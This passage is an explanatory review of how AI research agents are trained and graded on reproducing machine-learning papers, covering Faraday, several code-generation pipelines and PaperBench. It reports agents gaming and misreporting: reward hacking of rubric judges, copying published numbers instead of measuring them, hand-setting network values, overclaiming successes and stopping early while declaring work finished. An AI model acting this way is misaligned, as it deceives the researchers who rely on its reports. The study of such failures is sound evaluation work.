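| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.34 |

The model learns most from the best and worst attempts and nothing from the two average ones. An attempt that scores 0.7 has a positive advantage here, but its advantage would be negative if the other seven had all scored 0.8. If all eight scores were equal, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

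The two right-hand columns differ less than they seem to. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that the leave-one-out figure is always the distance from the ordinary mean times *G* / (*G* − 1), where *G* is the number of attempts, which is 8/7 here. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a larger difference. When eight attempts are almost equally good, the division turns tiny differences, which may be only noise from the judge, into advantages as large as those in the table. Falck and colleagues do not say whether they kept the division.

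An hour's work consists of many turns, in each of which the model writes some text and usually runs a command. Plain GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a wasted command in a successful attempt gets as much encouragement as the decision that made it succeed. Falck and colleagues had the judge also give each turn a weight *u*_k for its share of the credit, and rescaled the weights so that

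Σ *u*_k *n*_k = Σ *n*_k,

where *n*_k is the number of tokens in turn *k*. Each token's advantage is the attempt's advantage times the weight of its turn. Say the best attempt above had three turns of 100, 200 and 100 tokens, and the judge gave the first turn three times the weight of the others. After rescaling, the weights are 2, 2/3 and 2/3. Tokens in the first turn get an advantage of 0.91 and the rest get 0.30, while the total over all 400 tokens stays the same. In an attempt with a negative advantage, the turns with the highest weights are the ones that training discourages most.

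GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model. Training compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model made the attempt. Under the limits Falck and colleagues chose, raising the probability of a token in a good attempt brings no further benefit once it has risen by 35%, and lowering the probability of a token in a bad attempt brings none once it has fallen by 15%. A small penalty also keeps the model close to the original Qwen.

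Each training step used eight attempts at each of ten tasks, for a total of about 53,000 attempts over 659 steps, or more than 200 per training task. To save money, the team spent the first 382 steps on 30-minute attempts with a smaller coding model, GPT-5.4 mini. The team didn't add the turn weights and triple grading until step 491. They seem to have been necessary by then, because when the team continued training a late version without turn weights, its scores collapsed after about 50 steps. A version that wrote all its own code, without Codex, did worse from the start and collapsed after about 300 steps.

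### What Faraday achieved

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code and with GPT-5.5 in Codex, each working alone with the same time and hardware. Each agent attempted every task eight times. Faraday had the highest average score on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks, well above the roughly one third expected if the three agents were equally good. On the held-out tasks, Faraday improved on Claude by an average of 6% and on Codex by 8%.

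The 73% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Faraday had trained on those same figures hundreds of times. The held-out result is a better measure of what it learned, and it shows a real but modest advantage.

The clearest evidence that training helped is the comparison with the untrained Qwen model. It had the same instructions and access to Codex, but it scored lowest of all the agents, below Codex working alone. Having a small model manage Codex lowered its scores until that model was trained. In another test, the team took a version of Faraday that had only worked with GPT-5.4 mini and paired it with GPT-5.5. Its scores on the held-out tasks rose without further training, so it had learned more than how to work with GPT-5.4 mini.

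Improving the prompt did not produce a similar gain. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the Codex prompt 24 times, with access to all earlier attempts and the judge's comments on them. The final version, which included instructions to train the real mechanism and not to stop with 40 minutes left, scored hardly better than the original. But the rewriting drew on only about 1,900 attempts, at 80 per rewrite, compared with 53,000 for Faraday. The test therefore rules out an easy fix through prompting, but perhaps not one found with more attempts.

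Falck and colleagues also read the attempts in which Faraday led by the widest margins. One task came from the paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills in the game Minecraft, and tested whether skills carry over to new crafting tasks. Faraday had its agent learn the skills first. Claude's best attempt started with a hand-written library that already contained the solutions, so it could not test whether learned skills carried over. In an LSTM task, when training failed, Codex set the network's values by hand. Faraday stopped it and found settings under which training worked.

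On the training tasks, the judge gave Faraday higher average scores than Claude for the depth of its experiments, support for the claim and resemblance to the original figure. The two matched on faithfulness to the paper's method and on scientific integrity. Much of Faraday's advantage may therefore come from doing more of the experiment within the hour, even though these examples make it look like the more honest experimenter.

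All the agents scored lower on newer papers, and the untrained Qwen's scores fell fastest. Newer experiments tend to need more computing power and are harder to scale down, and the models' training data contains less about them.

To test whether skill at small experiments carries over to large ones, the team gave Faraday and Claude eight further tasks with up to eight hours and eight GPUs. Faraday scored higher on five, which is close to what chance would produce with one attempt per agent and task.

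### Whether to believe the judge

Faraday was trained on scores from the same judge that measured its lead over Claude and Codex. Neither Claude nor Codex was trained on those scores, and only the rewritten Codex prompt drew on the judge's comments, so part of Faraday's lead could come from habits that raise the judge's scores without improving the science.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. The team trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, with one model judge scoring its answers against a rubric. Three stronger judges from different companies then graded the same answers. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose steeply while the stronger judges' score levelled off. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit on medical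 questions, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The most common error was to credit a criterion that asked for two things when the answer contained only one. With a much better training judge, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15% and 21% and did not grow.

Faraday's judge is stronger than either of these and can run code before it decides, so this kind of error is probably less common. But Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem that remained even with the strong judge. Graders who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without one preferred the untrained model. Training had made the model's answers more complete, because the rubrics rewarded things for being present, but also less accurate and less concise. Falck and colleagues hid the rubric from Faraday partly to prevent such effects, but Mahmoud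 and colleagues' model did not see its rubrics during training either, and it still learned to exploit them through the scores.

Falck and colleagues suggest that judging whole attempts afterwards may be safer than a fixed test, because it gives the model a "moving target". As evidence, they report that Faraday took fewer shortcuts than the other agents in the attempts they read. This is encouraging, but those were the attempts with the largest margins in Faraday's favour. The judge's standards probably also change little, since the same model grades against the same rubric every time. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a model judge and could reliably get the trained model to exploit them.

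A second judge from another company would have been a simple check. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trained a model of the same size to write sections of papers, using a Qwen model as the judge, and deliberately switched to GPT-5.6 for the evaluation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger outside judge. Nobody has published such a comparison for Faraday. The judge runs on GPT-5.5 and might favour work by its own model, but that suspicion is easier to dismiss, because the Codex competitor also ran on GPT-5.5 and still lost to Faraday.

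Falck and colleagues checked the judge against people instead. They paid researchers who had a PhD or were completing one to rank attempts without knowing which agent had made them. In one study, 19 people produced 76 rankings of six attempts each, on ten tasks. The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The chance that two rankings put a given pair of attempts in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2.

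| Who is compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with a person | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge with a person | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubric judge agrees with people only slightly more often than chance. It could hardly do much better, since the experts agreed with each other on only 65% of pairs. The team also picked tasks on which the rubric judge and the simpler judge disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. When the two judges ranked a pair in opposite orders, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.109). The study establishes that the rubric judge is consistent, but it gives much less support to the claim that the judge has captured expert taste, because a judge can consistently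 apply the wrong criteria.

The second study asked people to compare the agents directly, but only in cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both Claude and Codex. Eleven people produced 41 rankings of one attempt by each agent, and put Faraday first in 29 of them (71%). This result looks much stronger than the first study's, and it confirms that a large lead in the judge's scores usually corresponds to something experts can see. But as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show that experts would prefer Faraday on a typical task. In addition, the figure came from the training set in 18 of the 29 tasks.

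For four of the papers, the original authors also looked at Faraday's version of one of their figures. Their comments were mixed. They praised a "nice and clever toy task design", for example, but found one chosen problem "probably too easy" and some of the code needlessly convoluted.

These results suggest that training made the Qwen model much better at directing research code, and that Faraday is at least competitive with the larger agents on tasks of this size. It is still unclear whether Faraday is better than them on average. Having people rank the agents' work on a random sample of held-out tasks would settle this.

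### What the models already knew

Contamination is a serious concern because Falck and colleagues chose famous papers, partly so that their human raters would know them. The models had almost certainly seen many of these papers, including some of the figures, before the experiment.

The team removed the figure from the PDF, banned the original paper and any code based on it, and gave the judge a full record of the attempt so that it could catch violations. These measures stop an agent from looking up the answer during the hour, as long as the judge catches violations, but they don't stop a model from remembering it. Falck and colleagues respond that they are studying the process of reproduction, and that no model can have memorised the process behind a figure because nobody recorded it. The original experiments also ran under very different limits of time and hardware. This is a good answer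 for failed runs and discarded ideas, but it is less convincing for the method itself, since many well-known papers have public code, often in several versions, which a model may remember.

The held-out tasks do not rule out contamination. Faraday had not practiced on their papers, but the papers go back to 2012 and include famous work such as AlphaFold 3, so Qwen and GPT-5.5 could have been trained on text about them earlier. Contamination could explain the lower scores on newer papers, but so could the heavier computing demands of recent research. *ResearchCodeBench*, a test in which models implement ideas from recent papers, found a similar drop. Of its 20 papers, 13 appeared after every tested model's training cutoff, and the models did sharply worse on those.

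Contamination casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking. Faraday and the Codex competitor both used GPT-5.5 to write the code, so both could benefit from anything it had memorized, and memorization cannot easily explain why one scored higher. It does make it uncertain how well any of these agents would do on a paper with a new method.

Falck and colleagues tested that question with imaginary papers, which Claude Opus 4.8 made by rewriting ten real papers in two ways, moving the same claim to a different dataset or changing the claim. The judge preferred Faraday's attempts to Codex's on 19 of the 20. The versions on other datasets are a sensible test, since remembering the published result helps less. The versions with a changed claim are harder to interpret because most of them reverse the original finding. One, for example, claims that a correction in a popular training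 method makes no difference, when the real paper found that it did. If the real paper was right, an experiment done honestly should contradict the imaginary one, and a high score for matching the imaginary paper's figure would reward the wrong behaviour.

The same difficulty would arise with real papers if developers used this method on a large scale. Falck and colleagues estimate that papers from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS alone could provide 36,000 tasks a year. These tasks would not need the original code, so practice avoids the shortage of paper-and-code pairs that limits imitation. But some published results are wrong. If a judge compared each attempt with the published figure, it would mark down an agent that correctly failed to reproduce a wrong result, and training would teach the agent to find the expected result. Falck and colleagues have mostly avoided this so far by choosing highly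 cited papers, and they write that a larger version would need judges that can detect when a result does not replicate.

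## How a system turns a paper into working code

Researchers write papers to explain ideas, and they leave out many decisions that the results depend on. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent reimplement four papers and found typical gaps. One paper gives the equations of a test system but not the amount of noise added to the data, and it describes a fluid simulation without supplying the simulated data. Two others point to public datasets but don't list the data points used for training or the random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in a program.

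When a language model guesses such a detail wrong, the code may still run. For example, the model might replace the paper's algorithm with an ordinary training loop and still get plausible results. Several teams have tried to prevent this with systems that make the model plan, follow written requirements or learn from test runs. These systems do much better than a single prompt. Their advantage over a strong general coding agent is less certain, and switching to a better model can help more than improving the system around it.

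### What papers leave out

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, sort the missing details using a scheme from Harry Collins, who studied how scientists reproduce each other's work. Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words:

- Relational knowledge is what authors omit because they expect readers to know the related work, such as a component they took unchanged from an earlier paper.
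- Somatic knowledge comes from practice, such as seeing from a training log that something has gone wrong.
- Collective knowledge consists of habits that a research community shares, such as the usual range for a setting.

Li and colleagues make these definitions precise by specifying what an agent needs to get a decision right. Missing knowledge is relational if the paper is not enough but the code of the papers it cites is, somatic if the agent also has to run its own code, and collective if it needs many implementations from across the field. The size of the gap therefore depends on the agent as well as the paper, because a model that has seen more research code can fill in more by itself.

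The PaperRepro system starts with the cited papers that have public code. Five language model reviewers rank these papers by how relevant their implementations are, and the system keeps the best few. It then labels each component as something to reuse, adapt or write from scratch. If two papers have code for the same component, it compares their relevance weights and adds a bonus of 0.15 for code that needs no changes. In one case, an earlier system called FREEDOM had ready-made code with a weight of 0.45, and another called LATTICE had code that needed adapting, with a weight of 0.37. The bonus raised FREEDOM's score to 0.60, so PaperRepro selected its code, which matched the choice in the official repository.

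Next, PaperRepro runs the code, compares the results with the published ones, and makes repairs until the two are close or it runs out of attempts. To build collective knowledge, the system reproduces 191 other papers three times before the test, in groups with similar implementations. It records patterns that recur in more than half of a group and improve results on a separate set of papers. In one field, the first round produced basic engineering rules, such as keeping all data on the same device, and later rounds added training tricks and design advice.

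The test covered 40 papers on recommendation, time series and graph learning, all from 2025 or later, and every system used Claude Opus 4.5. The team compared each score *a* from the official code with the score *b* from the generated code:

gap = |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*).

PaperRepro's average gap was 10.0%, against 34.7% for AutoReproduce, an earlier system that also draws on the code of cited papers. Code that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%, so these averages mix crashes with near misses. The team also removed parts of PaperRepro one at a time, with these average gaps in two of the fields:

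| System | Recommendation | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| PaperRepro, complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without matching of components | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without collective knowledge | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selection of relevant papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and repairing | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| AutoReproduce | 33.2% | 36.5% |

Running the code made the largest difference. PaperRepro's lead over AutoReproduce depends on collective knowledge, which it gains by first working through papers from the same fields. Without that knowledge, it does slightly worse than AutoReproduce. This preparation takes substantial resources, and a new field may have few papers to use.

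The measure also favours PaperRepro because it scores how close the results are to the original ones, and the system repairs its code until they approach those results. The system could get closer results by adjusting settings rather than recovering the method. Human ratings reduce this concern. Three experts per task scored the code for fidelity to the method, experimental settings and completeness, and PaperRepro averaged 8.5 out of 10 against 6.2 for AutoReproduce.

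### PaperCoder: planning before coding

PaperCoder, the system that *Paper2Code* introduced, splits the job of implementing a paper into small steps and gives each one to a language model, along with the output of the earlier steps. It works from the paper alone, without looking at related code, and doesn't run the code it writes.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall plan | The paper | A summary of what to implement: model components, training objective, data processing and evaluation |
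| Architecture design | The paper and the overall plan | A list of files, a diagram of their main parts and a diagram of how those parts interact |
| Logic design | All of the above | The order in which to write the files, and the logic of each |
| Configuration | All of the above | A settings file, config.yaml, with the hyperparameters and other options |
| Analysis, once per file | The paper and all four planning outputs | Notes on the file's purpose, inputs, outputs and dependencies, and on any constraints from the paper |
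| Coding, once per file | The paper, the planning outputs, the notes on this file and all the code so far | The finished file |

In symbols, the model generates file *i* as

*c*_i = LLM(*R*, *P*, *f*_i, *a*_i, *c*_1, …, *c*_(i−1)),

where *R* is the paper, *P* the planning outputs, *f*_i the file to write and *a*_i the notes on it. The earlier files *c*_1 to *c*_(i−1) are there for consistency. If a training script loads data through a function in another file, the model needs to know that function's name and what it returns.

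The team measured the effect of each step on 30 papers, using a language model to compare the generated code with the authors' own and score it from 1 to 5. Code generated from the whole paper in a single prompt scored 3.28. Adding an overall plan raised the score to 3.40, but adding the architecture design lowered it to 3.13. The team attributes the drop to listing the files without giving an order. Adding the order raised the score to 3.60, and the configuration and analysis steps raised it to 3.72.

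The team also asked 25 first authors to rank repositories that different systems had generated from their papers, without telling them which system had made which. Of the 25, 22 ranked PaperCoder's version first, and 92% said that the best PaperCoder repository would make reproduction easier than starting from scratch. This is good evidence that the code is a useful start, since few people know a method better than its first author. But PaperCoder was competing against weak alternatives: single prompts with the abstract or the full paper, and two general systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which several models play the roles of a software team. Participants also spent only about 45 minutes on ten repositories, which is enough time to skim the code but not to run the experiments.

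PaperCoder's repositories were less than half as long as the authors' own and averaged 7 files instead of 28. Many of the errors were in how data was formatted and loaded, which papers often describe poorly. For five papers, the team repaired the code by hand until it ran, changing 0.81% of the lines on average. They did not report whether the results then matched the papers. When Li and colleagues ran PaperCoder with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, its average gap was 58%. That figure comes from a competing team, but it suggests that code can look right to a reader and still fall far short of reproducing the result.

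### Requirements that the code has to meet

PaperCoder's plans are ordinary text, and a later step can overlook a detail or simplify it. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ReproAgent*, turn the plan into a list of numbered requirements, which they call a contract. Their published example concerns elastic weight consolidation, a way to stop a network from forgetting an old skill while it learns a new one. The paper in question trains the network to reduce

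*L* = *L*_RL + (λ/2) Σ *F*_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Here *L*_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, θ_i is a parameter of the network, and θ*_i is its value before the new training. *F*_i measures how much the old skill depends on that parameter, so the formula penalizes changes to important parameters most.

ReproAgent stores the formula as a requirement, with its location in the paper and three things the code must do: calculate *F* from the original network, add the penalty to the loss, and set λ to 10,000 by default. It then assigns the requirement to a file. When the model writes that file, it must record which part of the code meets which requirement. A review step checks each of the three things and reports whether the requirement is met, missing, in the wrong place or inconsistent with the paper. If the check fails, the system repairs only the affected files and protects the requirements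 that already pass.

ReproAgent also attaches code from related repositories to each requirement, but never from the paper's official repository. The match can be poor. For the formula above, the system picked the opening lines of a generic network layer, which contain nothing about *F* or the penalty, and gave the match a confidence of 1.0. It apparently picked them because the formula and the layer both involve parameters.

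Hu and colleagues tested ReproAgent on PaperBench Code-Dev, which scores generated code for 20 papers against rubrics without running the experiments. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReproAgent tied with DeepCode, an earlier system that combines a plan with code search and memory. ReproAgent scored 73.7 out of 100 and DeepCode 73.5, and each was ahead on ten papers. With the weaker Gemini 3 Flash, ReproAgent clearly led a system called AiScientist, 39.7 to 30.5. Removing the related code lowered ReproAgent's score with Gemini by 18.1 points, and removing the requirements lowered it by 14.1. Related code may help mostly by showing how to organize an experiment. On one paper where removing it lowered the score especially sharply, the model still identified what to build but no longer saved the expected checkpoints and training records.

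*PaperCompiler* (Liu, Pham and Yoon, 2026) uses a similar list of requirements but also labels each detail as supported by the paper, dependent on an outside source, inferred by the model, or unresolved. This keeps guesses from being treated as facts in later steps. Each requirement also lists simplifications that the code must not make. For example, one paper in the test builds a network layer from every valid way of grouping certain indices. PaperCoder's code used only one grouping, so it ran but left out most of the method, while PaperCompiler's code used them all.

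When both systems used o3-mini to write code for 90 papers, PaperCompiler scored 4.15 out of 5 for similarity to the authors' code, and PaperCoder scored 3.65. The judge rated 6.1% of its criticisms of PaperCompiler's code as severe, compared with 13.2% for PaperCoder. However, mismatches between files, such as one file calling another incorrectly, made up 4.0% of criticisms for PaperCompiler and 2.3% for PaperCoder. PaperCompiler also used about 1.7 times as many tokens.

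The gain in faithfulness is convincing because both systems had the same model and input. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether the repositories run or reproduce any results, and a written requirement doesn't guarantee that the code will meet it. For a paper called SEABO, on which PaperCoder had a perfect score, the plan included a setting that the finished code would not run, and the program used dummy data if it had no path to the real dataset.

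PaperCompiler selects the relevant requirements for each file. In a test on nine papers, this step improved the score only when the judge had the original code. When Liu and colleagues gave every file the whole list of requirements instead, the score from a judge that saw only the paper rose from 4.57 to 4.72, but the score from a judge that also had the original code fell from 4.38 to 4.11.

### Replanning as the repository grows

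A plan written before any code exists can also go out of date. Once the model has written a few files, other files have to fit their function names and data formats, and some of the original assumptions may turn out to be wrong. *DeepRepro* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes a new, smaller plan in every round. The system keeps the original plan, a list of finished and remaining files, a short summary of each finished file, and any errors found. It uses these to choose a small group of related files to write or repair next, and gives each group instructions, an order and checks. It stops when there is nothing left to write or repair.

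With GPT-5.4, DeepRepro averaged 84.2 on five PaperBench papers, 1.3 points ahead of DeepCode. It averaged 75.1 on all twenty, so the five were easier than most. Detailed replanning contributed little to the 84.2, since a faster mode that just picks the next files reached 82.1. It helped more when a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the code. Detailed plans from GPT-5.4 raised that average from 77.6 to 81.2, though some of the gain may come from the stronger model doing more of the work.

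### Whether special pipelines still help

PaperCoder's results suggest that a pipeline of fixed steps helps some models much more than others. On PaperBench Code-Dev, PaperCoder scored 45.1 with o3-mini, while the better of two simple agents scored 16.4. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was smaller, at 51.1 to 35.4. With o1, the simple agent led by 43.3 to 38.3, but it cost about $400 per paper, compared with $9 for PaperCoder. The choice of model can also matter more than the pipeline. ReproAgent gained 34 points when Hu and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than it gained from either part of its contract.

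Two direct comparisons with general coding agents still favour the pipelines. On the five PaperBench papers, DeepRepro beat Cursor by 17.7 points and Codex by 23.2. Song and colleagues do not say which models Cursor and Codex used, so the gap may partly reflect weaker models. Li and colleagues ran every system on Claude Opus 4.5, which makes their comparison cleaner. OpenHands, a general coding agent, had an average gap of 66%, compared with 10% for PaperRepro, but PaperRepro had the advantage of practice on 191 papers. A fairer test would give the general agent the same notes, related code and number of attempts.

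An extra layer can also make results worse. In the experiment with Faraday, an untrained manager model lowered Codex's scores. The parts of a pipeline most likely to remain useful are those that give the model information it lacks, such as other people's code or the result of a run. A strong agent can more easily split the work into steps by itself.

Hans and Bilionis tried a simpler approach in July 2026. They gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, a written procedure and some checking scripts, and let it organize the coding. The agent first lists the results it has to reproduce and decides what will count as a match for each. It works on one result at a time, writes down its assumptions about missing details, and runs every experiment through a recorder that also keeps failed attempts. The scripts accept a match only if the files link the result to a successful run, its code and settings, and the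 relevant passages in the paper. They also reject direct copies of the paper's figures. The job passes the final check when the agent has matched every result and written a report covering them all.

The agent attempted each of four papers on scientific machine learning three times, without the authors' code. All twelve runs passed the completion gate and together matched 158 targets. Each run took between 1.2 and 13 hours. This shows that a general agent can start from the text of these papers and finish the experiments, which most of the pipeline studies did not test.

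The agent chose both the targets and the pass marks, which makes its perfect record less impressive. For one paper it listed 8 targets in two runs and 25 in the third, where it counted the panels of a figure separately. Hans and Bilionis therefore checked 13 numerical results themselves, using fixed limits based on the accuracy reported in the papers. Across the three runs, 37 of the 39 values were within the limits. The agent had marked the other two as matched, but their errors were 4.8% against a limit of 1% and 16.4% against a limit of 10%.

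The study also had no runs without the procedure, so its results don't show how much the procedure helped. The four papers date from 2016 to 2023, and GPT-5.4 may have seen code for them in training. A stronger test would use papers published after the model's training ended, with someone else choosing the targets.

### One equation, from the paper to a corrected run

One of the four papers, from 2017, trains a neural network to find the unknown constants in an equation from data. A test case is Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow:

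*u*_t + λ₁ *u* *u*_x − λ₂ *u*_xx = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity at time *t* and position *x*, and the subscripts stand for derivatives. The constant λ₂ is the viscosity, which smooths out sharp changes in velocity. The network produces an estimate *û* of the velocity, and training reduces

mean of (*û* − *u*)² + mean of *f*²,

where *f* is the left-hand side of the equation with *û* in place of *u*. The first term makes the network fit the data, and the second makes it obey the equation. Training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ along with the network's parameters.

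The paper doesn't list the data points that its authors used for training. The example below follows the procedure of Hans and Bilionis, but the assumptions and numbers are invented:

1. The agent adds λ₂ to its list of targets and decides that an error of up to 10% will count as a match.
2. In a specification file, it copies the equation and notes that the training points are missing. It assumes that points from the early part of the simulation will do.
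3. It writes one file that calculates *f* and a configuration file that contains the range of times and the random seed.
4. It runs the experiment. The true value of λ₂ is 0.00318, but the network finds 0.00370. The error is 16%, so the result fails.
5. The agent looks for the cause. Early in the simulation the velocity changes smoothly, so *u*_xx is small and λ₂ has little effect on the data. The agent changes its assumption and draws points from the whole simulation.
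6. The second run gives 0.00320, an error of less than 1%. The agent links the target to this run, and the recorder keeps the first one with its original settings.

The reason for the correction matters because trying new random seeds until the error fell below 10% would have meant selecting runs that agreed with the paper. The recorder keeps the rejected runs, so a reader can check whether the agent did this.

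In the three real runs, the errors in λ₂ were 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. All are within the 10% limit, but the largest is about 500 times the smallest. The number of corrections also varied. Across all twelve runs, the agent replaced 25 experiments or checks with corrected versions. Eleven of those came from one run on one paper, which needed 71 executions. The other two runs on that paper needed 12 executions each and no corrections.

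## How a reproduction is graded

The agent in Hans and Bilionis's study set its own pass marks, and two of the results it accepted missed the limits the researchers set. An outside grader removes that problem but still can't rely on matching numbers alone. An agent can get the right number with the wrong method, for instance by copying it from the paper, or follow the method faithfully and miss the number because of a different random seed, different hardware or a mistake in the original paper.

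In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), four agents each tried to reproduce 100 machine learning papers. In 9 of the 400 attempts, the main failure was that the agent repeated a number from the authors' files instead of measuring it. In 76, the agent ran a faithful experiment but got a result outside the permitted margin. No person had repeated the experiments on the same computers, so the team could not tell how many of those 76 misses were the agent's fault.

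The agents' own reports were unreliable. The agents reported success in 128 attempts, and the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported only 19 and had 27.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025, is the best-known test of reimplementation. It uses 20 papers from the Spotlight and Oral presentations at ICML 2024, the ones the conference features most prominently. It excludes papers that needed several linked machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. It also excludes papers that did not give enough detail to reproduce, so the 20 are easier to reimplement than typical papers.

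Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. Together the rubrics have 8,316 items, each narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The authors also wrote clarifications for the agent to read alongside the paper. These supply some of the missing details that an agent would normally have to guess.

The agent does not see the rubric. It may use the internet, but not the authors' code or anyone else's reproduction of the paper. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and disqualified 10 of 646 attempts. The agent must submit a repository with a script that runs all the experiments. The team then copies the repository to a fresh machine with one GPU and runs the script there, so a results file left over from the agent's own session earns no credit. The grader also has to check how the code works, because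 a script could simply print the published number.

### From 8,316 items to one score

Each rubric is a tree. The top stands for the whole paper, the branches for its main contributions and their parts, and the tips for single items, which a model judge marks 1 or 0. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the parts directly below it:

*S* = Σ *w*_i *s*_i / Σ *w*_i,

where *s*_i is the score of part *i* and *w*_i is its weight. The weights reflect how important a part is, whatever its difficulty. Suppose a paper has three parts with weights 2, 1 and 1, and the agent's scores on them are 1, 0.5 and 0. Then

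*S* = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 2.5 / 4 = 0.625.

The 0.5 must be the score of a branch, since a single item can only pass or fail. The branch could have two equally weighted items, one of which passed. The same calculation is repeated up to the top of the tree to give the paper's score, and the benchmark score is the average over the 20 papers.

Splitting the work this finely makes a large difference to the grade. In one experiment, Starace and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the same submission at different levels of detail. The submission scored 0.93 when o3-mini gave one overall mark, 0.30 with the rubric merged into 30 items, and 0.25 with all 361 items. Without a checklist, the judge apparently gave credit for work that looked complete. Faraday's judge scored each attempt on only five broad dimensions, which left more room for that kind of error.

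PaperBench has three kinds of item. The table shows the number of each, with the average scores of the best agent in the main test and of the best human attempts. The human attempts cover only three papers.

| Kind of item | What the judge decides | Items | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | Does the source code correctly implement this part of the paper? | 3,674 | 35.4% | 72.4% |
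| Code executed | Did this experiment run when the script ran? | 4,076 | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| Result matched | Does the outcome agree with the paper? | 566 | 0.7% | 8.9% |

A result item does not always require an exact number. One such item is met if removing a component lowers the average score in every setup, as the paper found. When grading result items, the judge sees the script, its log and the output files, but not the rest of the source code. A submission that uses the wrong method but happens to get the right outcome can therefore pass the result item and lose marks only on the code items.

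In principle the result items would be enough, because replicating a paper means matching its results. Starace and colleagues added the other items so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. With result items alone, every agent they tested would have scored close to zero.

### The scores in 2025

In the main test, each agent had up to 12 hours per paper and a simple harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored under 10%. Most of the models stopped early, often with a message that the work was finished. With a harness that kept the agent working until time ran out, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, which reversed their order.

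Claude earned almost all of its 21% for writing code. The scores in the table could hardly produce that total unless code items carried more than half the weight, in which case execution and results together added less than one percentage point. The agents' scripts also ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes out of a permitted 12 hours, which is too short for most training experiments.

For the human comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. Three people attempted each of four papers, working part-time on similar hardware, and could use AI assistants. After a week, only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after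 about a day.

This comparison favours the humans, since it compares the best of three people with the average of o1's attempts. When judging the agents, it also matters that even specialists who had chosen the papers they felt most confident about matched only 8.9% of the results in two days. A large part of the difficulty was therefore the amount of experimental work.

### What the 2026 scores measure

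Running full PaperBench is expensive, so Starace and colleagues also released Code-Dev, the version on which ReproAgent and DeepRepro were tested. It grades only the code items. Recent scores mostly come from this version. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models of that name, published a comparison in August 2026 that includes these:

| Reported | Model | What the judge graded | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
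| April 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Code, execution and results | o3-mini | 21.0% |
| April 2025 | o1 | Code only | o3-mini | 43.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Code only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Code only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.8% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Code only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Code only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% |

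Qwen's 93% is a Code-Dev score, but its table labels the test "PaperBench" and mentions Code-Dev only in a footnote, so a reader could easily conclude that scores had risen from 21%. The fair comparison is with o1's 43.4%, although o1 was graded by a different judge and ran in the harness that prevents early stopping, which Qwen did not use. The time limit was 12 hours in both years.

The improvement is still very large. The 2026 models also score well above the 72.4% that the best human attempts reached on code items, although those attempts covered three papers and had a different judge. Contamination may have raised the models' scores, because the authors' code is online for almost all of the 20 papers. Starace and colleagues warned in 2025 that future models might have learned this code in training.

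OpenAI also changed PaperBench when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It used only the ten papers with less than 10 gigabytes of external data and did not let the model browse the web. OpenAI reported that the model scored higher than any of the company's previous models, and that GPT-5.2-Codex beat it a month later on the same ten papers. By July 2026, when OpenAI revised its tests of AI self-improvement for GPT-5.6, they no longer included PaperBench. The company wanted more realistic tasks that run from start to finish.

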